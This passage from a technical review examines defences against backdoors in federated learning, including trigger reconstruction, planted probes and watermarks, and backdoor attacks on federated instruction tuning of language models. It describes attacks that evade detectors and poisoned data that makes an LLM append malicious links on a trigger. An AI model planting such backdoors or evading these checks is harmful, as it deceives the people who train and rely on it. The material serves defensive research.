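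The proof also does not use the reconstructed trigger, and a model can be close to a clean one and still contain a backdoor. In the linear classifier with an unused feature, changing one weight was enough to add one. Any evidence that FedGame stops backdoors therefore has to come from its experiments.

### Results against stamped triggers

The main experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten clients, six of them malicious. All ten took part in each of 200 rounds. The server held 10% of the training images as its clean data and used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. Scaling is the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and the distributed attack splits a patch trigger among several clients.

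| Attack and client data | Accuracy, no attack or defence | Accuracy, attack without defence | Accuracy, attack with FedGame | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLTrust | Attack success, FedGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, even | 81.08 | 80.51 | 74.81 | 99.80 | 99.46 | 8.92 |
| Scaling, uneven | 80.25 | 75.35 | 73.88 | 99.92 | 99.82 | 11.76 |
| Distributed, even | 81.08 | 80.90 | 73.18 | 93.44 | 66.58 | 8.81 |
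| Distributed, uneven | 80.25 | 80.15 | 73.52 | 95.03 | 74.35 | 10.62 |

FedGame keeps attack success rates close to the 8.39% and 9.67% that Jia and colleagues measured without any attack. Those no-attack rates are above zero, probably because about a tenth of the test images belong to the target class. FLTrust, which used the same clean images to compare the directions of updates, did much worse.

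In three of the four rows, the attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by less than 0.6 points, although the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. In all four, the undefended model was more accurate than the one trained with FedGame, so a server choosing between them by accuracy on clean data would have chosen the backdoored model.

FedGame's accuracy was 6 to 8 points below that of plain averaging without an attack. Much of the gap probably comes from losing the ordinary data of six clients out of ten. But Jia and colleagues don't report a run with the malicious clients removed by hand or a run of FedGame without an attack, so it is unclear how much comes from giving honest clients the wrong weights. On MNIST, the gap was at most 1.2 points under the same two attacks.

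Attack success rates stayed low when Jia and colleagues changed the conditions. When the server's clean data were traffic signs instead of CIFAR-10 photographs, the rate was at most 12.03%. With 80% of clients malicious on MNIST, it was 9.84%, compared with 99.95% under FLTrust. With 100 clients on CIFAR-10, it was 10.82%. An attacker that optimised the trigger's pixels reached 12.43%.

### When the search finds the wrong pattern

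Steps 1 and 2 always produce a trigger, even if nobody has planted one. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives an example from CIFAR-10 in which Neural Cleanse found a pattern with near-perfect success for the class "airplane", which no attacker had poisoned. The pattern looked like an actual airplane. Wang, Yao and colleagues' outlier test similarly flagged 23 uninfected labels along with the infected one in a model that recognises 1,283 faces.

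Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a multi-year US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They use the term "natural Trojans" for weaknesses that nobody planted, which they say models learn as shortcuts, for instance by associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit a natural Trojan much like a planted one, so a company checking a finished model may want to know about it. In federated learning, however, the server would be penalising clients for a weakness they did not plant.

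Suppose the reconstructed pattern looks like an airplane and makes most honest models classify stamped images as airplanes. If every honest client's score fell from 0.9 to 0.1, their relative weights would not change, because the server divides by the sum of the scores. But small differences between low scores can change the relative weights a lot. The model of an honest client with many photographs of planes might give the target label to 490 of 500 stamped images, while the others' models give it to 450. Their scores are then 0.02 and 0.10, so that client gets a fifth of the weight of each of the others, even though it is honest too. A malicious client whose backdoor uses a different trigger and target label could get full weight.

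Uneven data make this worse, as they did for ARGUS. A client whose model labels nearly everything "cat" gets an almost perfect score when the reconstructed target is "bird" and almost zero when the target is "cat".

Jia and colleagues tested a poor reconstruction by stopping the search after 20 steps instead of 100. Malicious clients still got low scores, and the attack success rate was 13.23%. But an unfinished search may still be heading toward the planted trigger, so the test gives little information about a complete search that ends at a natural pattern. The planted trigger was also about as easy to find as it could be, because six of the ten clients were pushing the same backdoor.

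A backdoor that builds up slowly can lower honest clients' scores along with the attacker's. If an attacker controls few clients and the backdoor is too weak to reconstruct at first, part of it may enter the global model. Honest clients start from that model, so their submissions will also respond to the trigger. Their scores will fall because the genuine score measures the whole submitted model rather than the client's changes. Subtracting the global model's score on the same stamped images would help, but FedGame does not do this.

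Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, a method that can sometimes recognise natural patterns. It finds the internal features that distinguish two classes and checks whether a reconstructed trigger changes mostly the same ones. If it does, the trigger is probably natural. For example, an airplane-shaped pattern changes the features that separate planes from other images, while a white square usually does not. They report that Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. It needs clean examples from both classes, so a server that has only pictures from outside the task could not use it.

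### Many labels and large triggers

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, so its running time grows with the number of labels. For the face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and the full scan took 5.2 hours. A federated server would have to repeat the scan every round, which would take about 43 days over 200 rounds. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the scan to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and completing only the promising ones, but 200 rounds would still take about 11 days. At 14.6 seconds per label, a single round on the Reddit model's 50,000-word vocabulary would take more than eight days.

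Triggers that affect only one class take even longer to find, because the search has to consider every pair of source and target labels. Ten labels make 90 pairs, and 1,283 labels make more than 1.6 million. Newer methods are much faster. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm, which concentrates on the labels where the trigger is shrinking fastest, reduced scanning time by 62 to 99%. For models that locate objects in a scene, older scanners needed about 50 hours per model, while a specialised one, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

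Larger triggers are harder to find because their masks are no longer unusually small. On 32 × 32 pixel traffic signs, Neural Cleanse failed to detect square triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels. When several triggers lead to the same label, it also finds only one at a time. Jia and colleagues tested FedGame with patches of up to 6 × 6 pixels.

### Triggers that are not patches

Later methods search for other kinds of image change. FeatureRE looks for a trigger's effect on hidden features, so it can also find changes of image style. Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% for it. UNICORN also learns a transformation of the input, such as a conversion to frequencies, that makes the trigger easier to describe. Across eight attack methods, its reconstructed triggers worked 95.60% of the time on average. FedGame can use any such method in step 2. When FeatureRE replaced Neural Cleanse,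 the attack success rate against FedGame was 10.36%. However, the attack still used a stamped trigger, so the test did not show whether FedGame can stop other kinds.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) starts from templates for general families of triggers: patches, blended images, colour filters, geometric distortions and learned triggers that can differ from image to image. The method changes a candidate trigger at random and keeps the change if it raises a smoothed version of the attack success rate. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that lower this score, to avoid getting stuck. It needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. The paper describes its detection results as almost perfect across the attacks, models and datasets tested. However, the method scans a single finished model, and the defender has to know the right family of triggers. *InverTune*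 (2025) extends reconstruction to models that match images with text, and is meant to cover triggers spread over the whole image.

The search can still fail. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) warns that when an attacker hides the trigger among the ordinary features of a class, an imprecise search may recover those features instead. Larger models, higher resolution and triggers that cover the whole image also make reconstruction harder. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a way of training the backdoor so that gradient-based searches miss it.

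Like ARGUS, all these methods search for a change to apply to clean images, but a semantic or edge-case backdoor need not respond to any such change. For example, a filter that turns every image green may not activate the green-car backdoor on a frog or a ship. The search would then probably return the smallest natural pattern, and FedGame would weight the clients by their response to that pattern. Probes from outside the task avoid this risk because they don't require an estimate of the trigger.

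## Planting an out-of-distribution probe before clients train

A server can easily collect images unrelated to its task, such as handwritten digits for a system that classifies photographs. Using them avoids Dao and colleagues' objection that a server holding clean task data defeats the purpose of federated learning. But testing a submitted model on such images reveals little unless the server knows how an honest model would respond. In two recent defences, the server therefore first trains the global model to assign certain labels to the unrelated images. It then sends the model to the clients and checks how much of this labelling remains after they have trained.

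### Why unfamiliar images alone settle little

Accuracy is undefined on images from outside the task, but the server could still check which labels a model assigns them. If a client has used digits as triggers for "bird", as in the SoDa attack by Xu and colleagues, its model will classify almost every digit as a bird.

However, honest models can behave in much the same way. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran handwritten characters through models that clients had trained on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 photographs. The malicious client's model gave most of the characters the attacker's label, but some honest models also put about 95% or more of them into a single class.

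They call this *OOD prediction bias*, the tendency of neural networks to assign out-of-distribution inputs to some arbitrary class with high confidence. An ordinary classifier has no way to answer "none of these". It computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes and scores of 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 73\% .$$

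In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying every input value by ten also multiplies the scores by ten. Scores of 2 and 1 become 20 and 10, and the probability of the higher-scoring class rises to 99.995%, although the input contains no better evidence for that class than before. This is an extreme case, because real images have a limited range of pixel values, but it shows that a network can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

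### How BackdoorIndicator plants and reads its probe

In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai (2024) began by planting two backdoors in an image network. They trained it to misclassify cars in front of a striped wall, then stopped and trained it on a pixel-pattern trigger instead. When both backdoors had the same target label, training the second helped preserve the first.

Their explanation is that triggered inputs are always out of distribution compared with ordinary images of the target class. Teaching a network to call one kind of strange input a bird therefore makes it more likely to keep calling other strange inputs birds. In BackdoorIndicator, the server plants the earlier backdoor itself:

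1. The server collects a few hundred OOD images and gives each a random label from the main task.
2. At the start of a round, it trains the global model on these images, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.
3. It sends this model to the selected clients, which train as usual.
4. It runs each submitted model on the OOD images and measures, for each label, how many still get the label it taught.
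5. It rejects a model if this share is too high for any label.

Honest training tends to erase the link between the probe images and the labels the server gave them, because nothing in the client's data reinforces it. Training a backdoor for "bird" tends to preserve that link for the images the server labelled "bird".

Let $P_k$ be the probe images to which the server gave label $k$, and let $G_t$ now be the global model with the probe planted. The survival rate for label $k$ and the rejection rule are

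$$s_k(u_i) = \frac{1}{|P_k|} \sum_{x \in P_k} \mathbf{1}\big[(G_t + u_i)(x) = k\big], \qquad \text{reject } u_i \text{ if } \max_k s_k(u_i) > \tau .$$

Because the server takes the maximum, it does not need to know the attacker's target. Li and Dai set $\tau$ to 95% for CIFAR-10 and for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They used 85% for CIFAR-100 because a backdoor preserves the probe less well when there are more classes. A server with a new task would have to find its own threshold.

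Batch normalisation needs special handling because the probe images have different statistics from ordinary ones. Suppose a channel has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2 on ordinary photographs, but mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1 on the probe images. A value of 0.9 is normalised to 2.5 with the ordinary statistics and to 1.0 with the probe's. If the server trained the model on the probe images with one set of statistics and tested it with the other, later layers would receive quite different inputs, and the model might seem to have lost what it learned from them. The server therefore restores the ordinary means and variances before it sends the model out, and corrects for the shift when it tests the returned models.

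### Detection rates and false alarms

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round, and the data were split very unevenly across clients (Dirichlet parameter 0.2). The probe was 800 images from CIFAR-100. One attacker took part in every round for 250 rounds, starting at round 400, 800 or 1,200. Li and Dai tested four kinds of trigger: semantic, pixel-pattern, edge-case and blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. They tried each with four ways of training the backdoor. Two of these, Neurotoxin and Chameleon, are designed to make the backdoor last longer. Neurotoxin trains it into weights that honest clients rarely change, and Chameleon adjusts how the network represents triggered images relative to others.

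The table gives a selection of results in per cent, all for attacks with a pixel pattern.

| Main task and attack | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, BackdoorIndicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain training | 99.2 | 15.0 | 78.3 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Chameleon | 81.6 | 19.4 | 80.2 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% of clients malicious | 93.8 | 19.4 | 91.3 | 6.1 |
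| CIFAR-100, plain training | 85.2 | 15.8 | 84.5 | 7.3 |
| EMNIST, plain training | 99.0 | 35.4 | 91.8 | 9.6 |

In the first of these attacks, FLAME, which compares the angles between updates, rejected 1.6% of the malicious updates and 44.0% of the honest ones. The attack success rate rose to 88.1%, higher than without a defence, because the server averaged the malicious update with fewer honest ones.

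A high detection rate doesn't always stop the backdoor. When clients had more similar data and the attacker trained more aggressively, BackdoorIndicator rejected 89.6% of the malicious updates, but the backdoor still worked 56.2% of the time. Over 250 rounds, 26 malicious updates were accepted. Li and Dai explain that aggressive training makes the model forget the probe faster. It also makes an update easier for distance-based methods to spot. With very uneven data, FLAME caught every update from the most aggressive of four attackers, 38.8% from the next most aggressive and almost none from the other two. The two approaches could therefore complement each other, and Li and Dai suggest replacing FLAME's clustering step with their test.

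The false alarms are harder to remove. A very small probe produces many of them by chance. With 100 images, each of ten labels has about ten images, so a model must keep all ten to exceed a 95% survival rate for that label. If an honest model independently keeps each image's label 80% of the time, it has an 11% chance of keeping all ten for a given label and a 68% chance of doing so for at least one label. With 800 images, the chance of exceeding 95% for at least one label is below 0.1%. In Li and Dai's experiments, honest rejections fell from 53.2% with 100 images to 23.5% with 200, but then levelled off and were still 19.3% with 1,100, so most of the remaining false alarms must have another cause.

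### How prediction bias misleads the test

Li and colleagues attribute these false alarms to out-of-distribution (OOD) prediction bias. If an honest client's model classifies nearly every OOD image as a dog, it will also predict "dog" for almost all the probe images that the server happened to label "dog". Its survival rate for that label will be close to 100% even if training has completely erased the association the server planted, and the server will reject it.

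Planting the probe appeared to make the bias worse. One client's models kept favouring the same class over time without a probe, but the favoured class changed a lot from round to round with BackdoorIndicator. Li and colleagues think this is because the labels are random. Two nearly identical handwritten sevens may get the labels "dog" and "ship", so the network has no regular pattern to learn.

The measure of bias is the standard deviation, across classes, of the share of OOD images a model assigns to each class. With ten classes, it is zero if the model spreads the images evenly and 30 percentage points if it puts them all in one class. BackdoorIndicator increased the bias compared with ordinary federated training, and clients with more biased models had more false alarms.

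The choice of probe images also affects how often the server rejects honest updates. In Li and Dai's tests on CIFAR-10, the server rejected 22.4% of honest updates when the probe came from CIFAR-100, which also contains photographs, 32.3% when it consisted of handwritten characters, and 41.3% when it was random noise. If the server's operator knows roughly what the clients' data look like, choosing a similar probe can reduce false alarms.

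### Coward's watermark

Coward uses the opposite interaction between backdoors. Li and colleagues first planted a backdoor for one class in a CIFAR-10 model, using WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the image. They then added a pixel-pattern backdoor for a different class. The first backdoor steadily lost effectiveness, much faster than it did under ordinary training. They call this a *collision*.

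Their explanation for both interactions is that the network places different triggers in a shared region of its internal representation, along with other unfamiliar inputs. A second backdoor with the same label reinforces the network's existing response to inputs in that region, while one with a different label overwrites it. Both experiments fit this account, but neither paper proves it, and Li and Dai say that the preserving effect still needs a theoretical explanation.

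To use the collision, the server plants a *watermark*, a backdoor of its own that an attacker's training should damage. It teaches the global model two lessons at once:

- *A fixed base mapping.* Every class of OOD images gets one class from the main task. For instance, all handwritten zeros become "airplane" and all ones become "car". Similar images thus get the same label, which makes the model's answers less erratic.
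- *A watermark mapping.* The server adds a trigger to a fifth of the images and gives all of these the same label, "ship" by default.

With $\ell_{\text{base}}$ and $\ell_{\text{mark}}$ for the losses on these two lessons, the server starts from the current global model $G_t$ and looks for a model $G$ that minimises

$$\ell_{\text{base}}(G) + \ell_{\text{mark}}(G) + \lambda \lVert G - G_t \rVert .$$

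The last term limits the change to the weights. As in BackdoorIndicator, the server switches the batch-normalisation statistics when it moves between the probe and the main task. Without this switch, honest clients' models also seemed to lose the watermark.

When the updates come back, the server measures the share of watermarked images that each submitted model still assigns to "ship", and rejects the model if the share is below 5%. BackdoorIndicator does the opposite and treats a high share as suspicious. Here, a bias towards "ship" helps an honest client pass instead of making it look malicious. A bias towards "dog" won't get the client rejected either, as long as the model still recognises the watermark's trigger.

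In a test with ten clients, the attacker trained honestly for 20 rounds before it began to plant a backdoor. The watermark then almost disappeared from its submissions, while the honest clients' models kept it. When the server chose ten of 100 clients at random, honest models mostly kept more than 50% of the watermark. Yet when the threshold was raised from 5% to 20%, the server rejected 13.9% of honest updates, up from 2.6%. A minority of honest clients must therefore lose nearly all of the watermark, and Li and colleagues say these are mainly clients with very uneven data.

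### One round with three clients

Suppose Ana has varied photographs, Ben has mostly pictures of dogs, and a malicious client is planting a backdoor for "bird". The table gives invented survival rates. For BackdoorIndicator, it shows three of the ten labels, and the rates for the other seven are all below 80%. For Coward, the watermark's label is "ship".

| Client | BackdoorIndicator: bird | dog | ship | Decision at 95% | Coward: watermark | Decision at 5% |
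|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62% | 70% | 55% | Accept | 68% | Accept |
| Ben | 8% | 97% | 4% | Reject | 35% | Accept |
| Attacker | 98% | 31% | 24% | Reject | 1% | Reject |

BackdoorIndicator rejects Ben because his model classifies nearly every unfamiliar image as a dog, but Coward accepts him because the model still recognises enough of the watermarked images. If that bias towards dogs were stronger and the watermark rate fell to 3%, Coward would reject him too.

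Now suppose the attacker's target is "ship". The attacker's training should then preserve the watermark, perhaps at 96%, and Coward would accept the malicious update. BackdoorIndicator would reject it because the survival rate for "ship" is high.

Li and colleagues did not report testing Coward with the same class as both the attacker's target and the watermark's label. They kept the target at class 0 and tried each of the nine other classes as the label. The server rejected at least 98.5% of malicious updates each time, and between 4.0% and 17.8% of honest ones. A server that picks the label at random from ten classes has a one in ten chance of picking the attacker's target. It could pick a new label every round so that the attacker benefits only occasionally, but occasional successes can be enough to plant a backdoor, as the 26 missed updates under BackdoorIndicator suggest.

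### Coward and BackdoorIndicator side by side

Li and colleagues compared the two methods using a single attacker with a pixel-pattern trigger. The figures are percentages of updates, and a smaller Dirichlet parameter means the data is split less evenly across clients.

| Main task | Dirichlet parameter | Malicious rejected, BackdoorIndicator | Malicious rejected, Coward | Honest rejected, BackdoorIndicator | Honest rejected, Coward |
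|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 23.0 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 93.0 | 99.0 | 31.0 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 47.0 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 76.0 | 98.0 | 43.6 | 8.6 |
| EMNIST | 0.9 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 57.8 | 1.6 |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 45.6 | 8.3 |

BackdoorIndicator and Coward differ mainly in how often they raise false alarms. In a CIFAR-10 round with one attacker, nine honest clients and very uneven data, BackdoorIndicator would reject about 2.8 honest updates and Coward about 0.9.

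The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to BackdoorIndicator because, for CIFAR-10, both methods used handwritten characters as the probe. When Li and colleagues switched to CIFAR-100 images, as in Li and Dai's original set-up, BackdoorIndicator's rate of rejecting honest updates fell from 24.0% to 14.2%. Coward's rate was lower, at 6.7%. With random noise as the probe, the rates were 57.4% for BackdoorIndicator and 12.7% for Coward, so Coward depends much less on a well-chosen probe.

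On CIFAR-100 with a probe from CIFAR-10, Li and Dai reported that BackdoorIndicator rejected 15.8% of honest updates, but Li and colleagues measured 44.6%. This discrepancy is harder to explain, though the papers divided the data differently and used different probe sizes. Dao and colleagues list many such differences between federated backdoor papers, so the size of Coward's advantage is less certain than its direction.

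Stealthier attacks gave mixed results. Against Neurotoxin with a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator rejected only 52.5% of malicious updates, and the attack success rate was 79.1%. Coward rejected 99.5%, and the attack success rate was 4.1%. Against Chameleon, Coward rejected more malicious updates than BackdoorIndicator (94.5% vs. 87.0%), but the backdoor worked more often (26.1% vs. 8.4%). Li and colleagues do not explain why. Some updates may contribute much more to a backdoor than others, which would make the number of missed updates a poor guide to the damage.

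Both methods test each client separately, so neither relies on malicious clients being a minority. When 70% of clients were malicious and all used the same backdoor, Coward rejected every malicious update and 11.2% of the honest ones. When the attackers had different triggers and targets, it rejected only 86.2% of the malicious updates. This contradicts the claim by Li and colleagues that Coward always caught at least 99% in tests with several attackers. Some of the attackers may have chosen the watermark's label as their target, but the paper does not break down the results by target.

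### Must a backdoor interact with the probe?

Li and Dai's claim that their method should work whenever a client tries to plant a backdoor holds for the attacks on which it succeeded, but not for neural networks in general. In the linear classifier with an unused feature, the attacker changes only that feature's weight. If the probe inputs don't use the feature either, the change doesn't affect them. The submitted model then keeps exactly as much of the probe as it would without the backdoor, and both methods treat the attacker like an honest client.

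More generally, the backdoor can change a survival rate by no more than the share of probe inputs that the backdoored model and its clean counterpart label differently. This is the same bound used in the argument about clean validation data. But ordinary backdoor training seems to change a network's response to unfamiliar images much more than its response to familiar ones, so a planted probe can detect a backdoor that a validation score misses.

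Edge-case backdoors are a difficult test of this because their triggers are natural photographs. When the attacker used plain training on edge-case images, BackdoorIndicator rejected 73.2% of malicious updates and kept the attack success rate at 12.1%. It rejected 83.9% of malicious updates with blended triggers and more than 95% with pixel patterns. FoolsGold, which looks for clients whose updates are too similar, rejected only 23.6% of the edge-case updates, and the attack success rate was 42.4%.

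The results were weaker when the attacker combined edge-case images with Chameleon:

| Attack begins at round | Malicious rejected (%) | Honest rejected (%) | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, BackdoorIndicator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 11.8 |
| 800 | 56.0 | 23.9 | 53.5 | 19.5 |
| 1,200 | 77.6 | 18.9 | 60.6 | 28.6 |

At round 400, the server rejected malicious and honest updates at almost the same rate. The backdoor was still weak, probably because it is hard to plant one early, when the model is changing quickly. By round 1,200, detection was much better, but the backdoor worked on more than a quarter of the edge-case images. Edge-case photographs look more like ordinary photographs than stamped images do, so training on them may do less to change the network's response to out-of-distribution inputs.

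Li and colleagues did not test Coward on edge-case backdoors. Their closest test used a semantic backdoor, which also relies on unmodified photographs. With its default watermark, Coward rejected 98.0% of malicious updates and 11.9% of honest ones, and the backdoor never worked. This is encouraging, but BackdoorIndicator also did better on other triggers than on edge cases. Neither paper reports results against SoDa, which trains directly on out-of-distribution images and so might interact particularly strongly with a probe.

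### What the probe does to the main task

Teaching a model wrong labels for out-of-distribution images could also damage its ordinary predictions. A penalty on weight changes limits this damage. Under BackdoorIndicator, main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.1% without the penalty and rose to about 86% with a stronger one. Detection remained good in both cases.

When the probe looked very different from the task data, restoring the ordinary batch-normalisation statistics was just as important. With handwritten characters as the probe, accuracy was 72.7% if the server left the probe's statistics in the model and 87.0% if it restored the ordinary ones. With CIFAR-100 images, whose statistics are closer to those of CIFAR-10, the difference was only half a percentage point.

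With both precautions, the loss of accuracy was small. Averaged over the 16 attacks that began at round 1,200, the global model's accuracy was 86.9% with BackdoorIndicator and 87.2% without a defence. Coward's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.1 to 1.6 points below Multi-Krum's in the main comparison, but at most 0.4 points below in the tests with stealthier attacks. Planting the probe also takes little extra computation. Ten training steps per round were enough for BackdoorIndicator, and Coward uses five by default.

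These averages give little information about clients with unusual data, whom both methods are more likely to reject. Ben's dog pictures are already common in the federation, so losing them would hardly affect overall accuracy. Rejection would do more harm for a client with images of a kind nobody else has, as it did for the client with WOW planes under Krum.

Coward also leaves a backdoor, its watermark, in the global model. Later training may weaken it, but the server plants it again each round. The server would therefore need to make sure that the model it deploys no longer contains the watermark, since anyone who knew the trigger could use it to influence the model's answers.

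### Attackers who know about the probe

Every selected client, including malicious ones, receives the model with the probe in it. BackdoorIndicator's protection depends on keeping the OOD images secret, and Li and Dai argue that an attacker without them cannot calculate its own survival rate. The server can publish the method and keep only the images private, like a cryptographic key, so this is compatible with the principle that a defence should not rely on a secret method. However, an attacker may not need the images to interfere with the test.

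Li and Dai tested BackdoorIndicator against an attacker that knew how it worked and tried to erase the probe from its own model. The server then rejected only 53.0% of malicious updates, and the attack success rate rose to 39.1%. When the server also limited the length of each update, it rejected 75.3%, and the success rate fell to 9.9%. The limit helps because erasing the probe usually requires moving the model further from the global model.

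An attacker has less to guess with Coward, because the watermark's label is one of a small number of classes. Li and colleagues tested an attacker that guessed the label and tried to keep the watermark intact. In the most successful version, the share of malicious updates that Coward rejected fell from 100% to 62.5%. Even so, the backdoor worked only 22.9% of the time in the global model, compared with 91.2% without a defence. Preserving a watermark for one class weakened the attacker's own backdoor for another, cutting the backdoor's success rate in the attacker's submitted models from 98.9% to 73.9%.

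This conflict protects the server only if the attacker's target label differs from the watermark's label. If they match, the backdoor should already preserve the watermark, so the attacker has no reason to preserve it separately. Neither paper tested whether a client could find the probe by inspecting the model it received. Coward's watermark is a backdoor, so methods for reconstructing triggers might reveal it, although searches for small patches are probably less effective at finding a warp that affects the whole image.

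## Backdoors in federated instruction tuning of language models

Most of the results so far concern image classifiers, but organisations can also use federated learning to adapt a large language model. *Instruction tuning* trains such a model to do what users ask, using instructions paired with good responses. In the federated version, these pairs stay with the clients. A score on clean validation data misses backdoors here for the same reason as it does with images, and it can also miss them because scorers usually check only part of the model's output.

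Sending billions of weights every round would be slow, so clients usually train only a small *adapter*. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two narrow matrices, $BA$, to get $W + BA$. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama 2 model with 6.7 billion weights, whose adapter has 16.8 million. The server averages the adapters, so a submitted model here is the frozen model plus one client's adapter.

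### What a validation score measures

The server can compute a submitted model's loss on held-out instructions. Let $x$ be an instruction and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens (words or parts of words) of a reference answer. The loss on this example is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) .$$

The model predicts each token of the reference answer from the reference tokens before it. The loss therefore measures the probability the model assigns to that answer, which can differ from the one it would generate on its own.

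Benchmarks are the other option. *FedLLM-Bench* (2024) uses six, including MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects), HumanEval (programming), and MT-Bench (conversation). In research on how much each client contributes to a federation, *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) found only scores based on accuracy or loss.

The earlier probability bound still applies to accuracy, so a backdoor that changes answers only on rare inputs can hardly change it. A triggered image in a classifier's validation set would count as an error, but a language model can answer correctly and then add something harmful. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a model that responds to "Firstly, how much does the sun weigh?" with the right mass, followed by an invitation to click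 on a malicious link. A scorer that checks only for the right number would accept this answer.

The addition would raise the loss only slightly. Suppose the reference answer has 20 tokens, the last of which marks the end, and the backdoor lowers the probability of that end marker from 0.9 to 0.001. The loss on this example, averaged over its tokens, rises by about 0.34. If it is the only triggered question among 1,000, the average loss across all the questions rises by about 0.00034.

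A ten-class image classifier can mislabel an image in only nine ways, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about $10^{450}$ different 100-token answers. A benchmark reduces each answer to a single score. Longer answers also give the server more text to search for suspicious content, but the server has to know what to look for.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, found that an attack could make a model less safe without lowering its benchmark score. They tuned Llama 2 with ten clients, three of which trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. In one test, the MT-Bench score was 4.19 with and without the attack. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of responses that a rule-based check counted as safe fell from 82.88% to 43.27%.

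*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1. As the share of malicious clients rose from zero to half, safe responses fell from 90.77% to 45.77%, while the MT-Bench score rose from 2.72 to 3.34. With different data for the honest clients, the MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 4.17 to 3.88.

These attacks have no trigger, so a server that ran AdvBench would detect them. To find a backdoor, the server's operator would have to guess both the trigger and the behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested backdoors that made models refuse requests, express negative opinions, answer forbidden questions or misclassify text. In one test, a Llama 2 model refused 1% of ordinary prompts and 91% of triggered ones.

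### Poison spread over honest clients

In the February 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, every client is honest. The attacker publishes poisoned examples on public platforms or contributes them to crowdsourced data, and clients collect them without noticing. Each affected client then trains on mostly good data that includes a few poisoned examples.

The study treats the backdoor as a signal that these clients' updates have in common. It splits an affected client's update roughly into

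$$u_i \approx (1-\lambda)\, u_i^{\text{task}} + \lambda\, u_i^{\text{backdoor}} + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the contribution of the poisoned data and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The backdoor parts point in similar directions, so averaging preserves them, while unrelated noise partly cancels out. For example, suppose ten updates each contain the same backdoor component of length 0.1 and independent noise of length 1. In the average, the backdoor component still has length 0.1, but the noise shrinks to about 0.32. Averaging has roughly tripled the backdoor's strength relative to the noise, whereas it would have shrunk a lone attacker's contribution to a tenth.

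To measure the signal, Zhao and colleagues estimate a backdoor direction $v$ from the difference between the mean updates of affected and clean clients. They then compare the part of the global update $u$ that lies along $v$ with the rest:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \text{proj}_v(u) \rVert^2}{\lVert u - \text{proj}_v(u) \rVert^2} .$$

Calculating this *backdoor signal-to-noise ratio* requires knowing which clients are affected, so it is a research tool and can't be used as a detector. It is also undefined when every client is affected. In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly at the start of training, peaked and then declined. Once a model reliably gives the attacker's answer, the poisoned examples produce little loss and so change the model little. The submitted models still contain the backdoor because they start from a global model that already has it.

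The experiments used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, ten clients with similar data, and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQuestions). The trigger was either the word "Firstly" or rare strings such as "cf" and "mn". Training lasted 100 rounds. The table gives results, in per cent, for training data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned and scattered throughout.

| Questions | Trigger | Vicuna, main-task accuracy | Vicuna, attack success | Llama 2, main-task accuracy | Llama 2, attack success |
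|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | "Firstly" | 47.35 | 94.46 | 45.72 | 99.51 |
| TriviaQA | Rare strings | 46.79 | 95.10 | 44.40 | 98.21 |
| SimpleQuestions | "Firstly" | 30.49 | 98.47 | 30.19 | 95.16 |
| SimpleQuestions | Rare strings | 30.87 | 98.06 | 29.95 | 92.79 |

The attack often worked with much less poisoned data. When 2% of every client's data was poisoned, the attack success rate was already above 70%, and it levelled off near 95% once the poisoned share reached 6%. Main-task accuracy fell only slightly as that share grew.

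Spreading the poisoned data across more clients also made the backdoor more effective. When four of the ten clients had 10% poisoned data, which is 4% of all the data, the backdoor worked a little over 60% of the time. Half as much poisoned data, spread across all ten clients, made the backdoor work more often than that. When only one client had poisoned data, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time.

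### Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL

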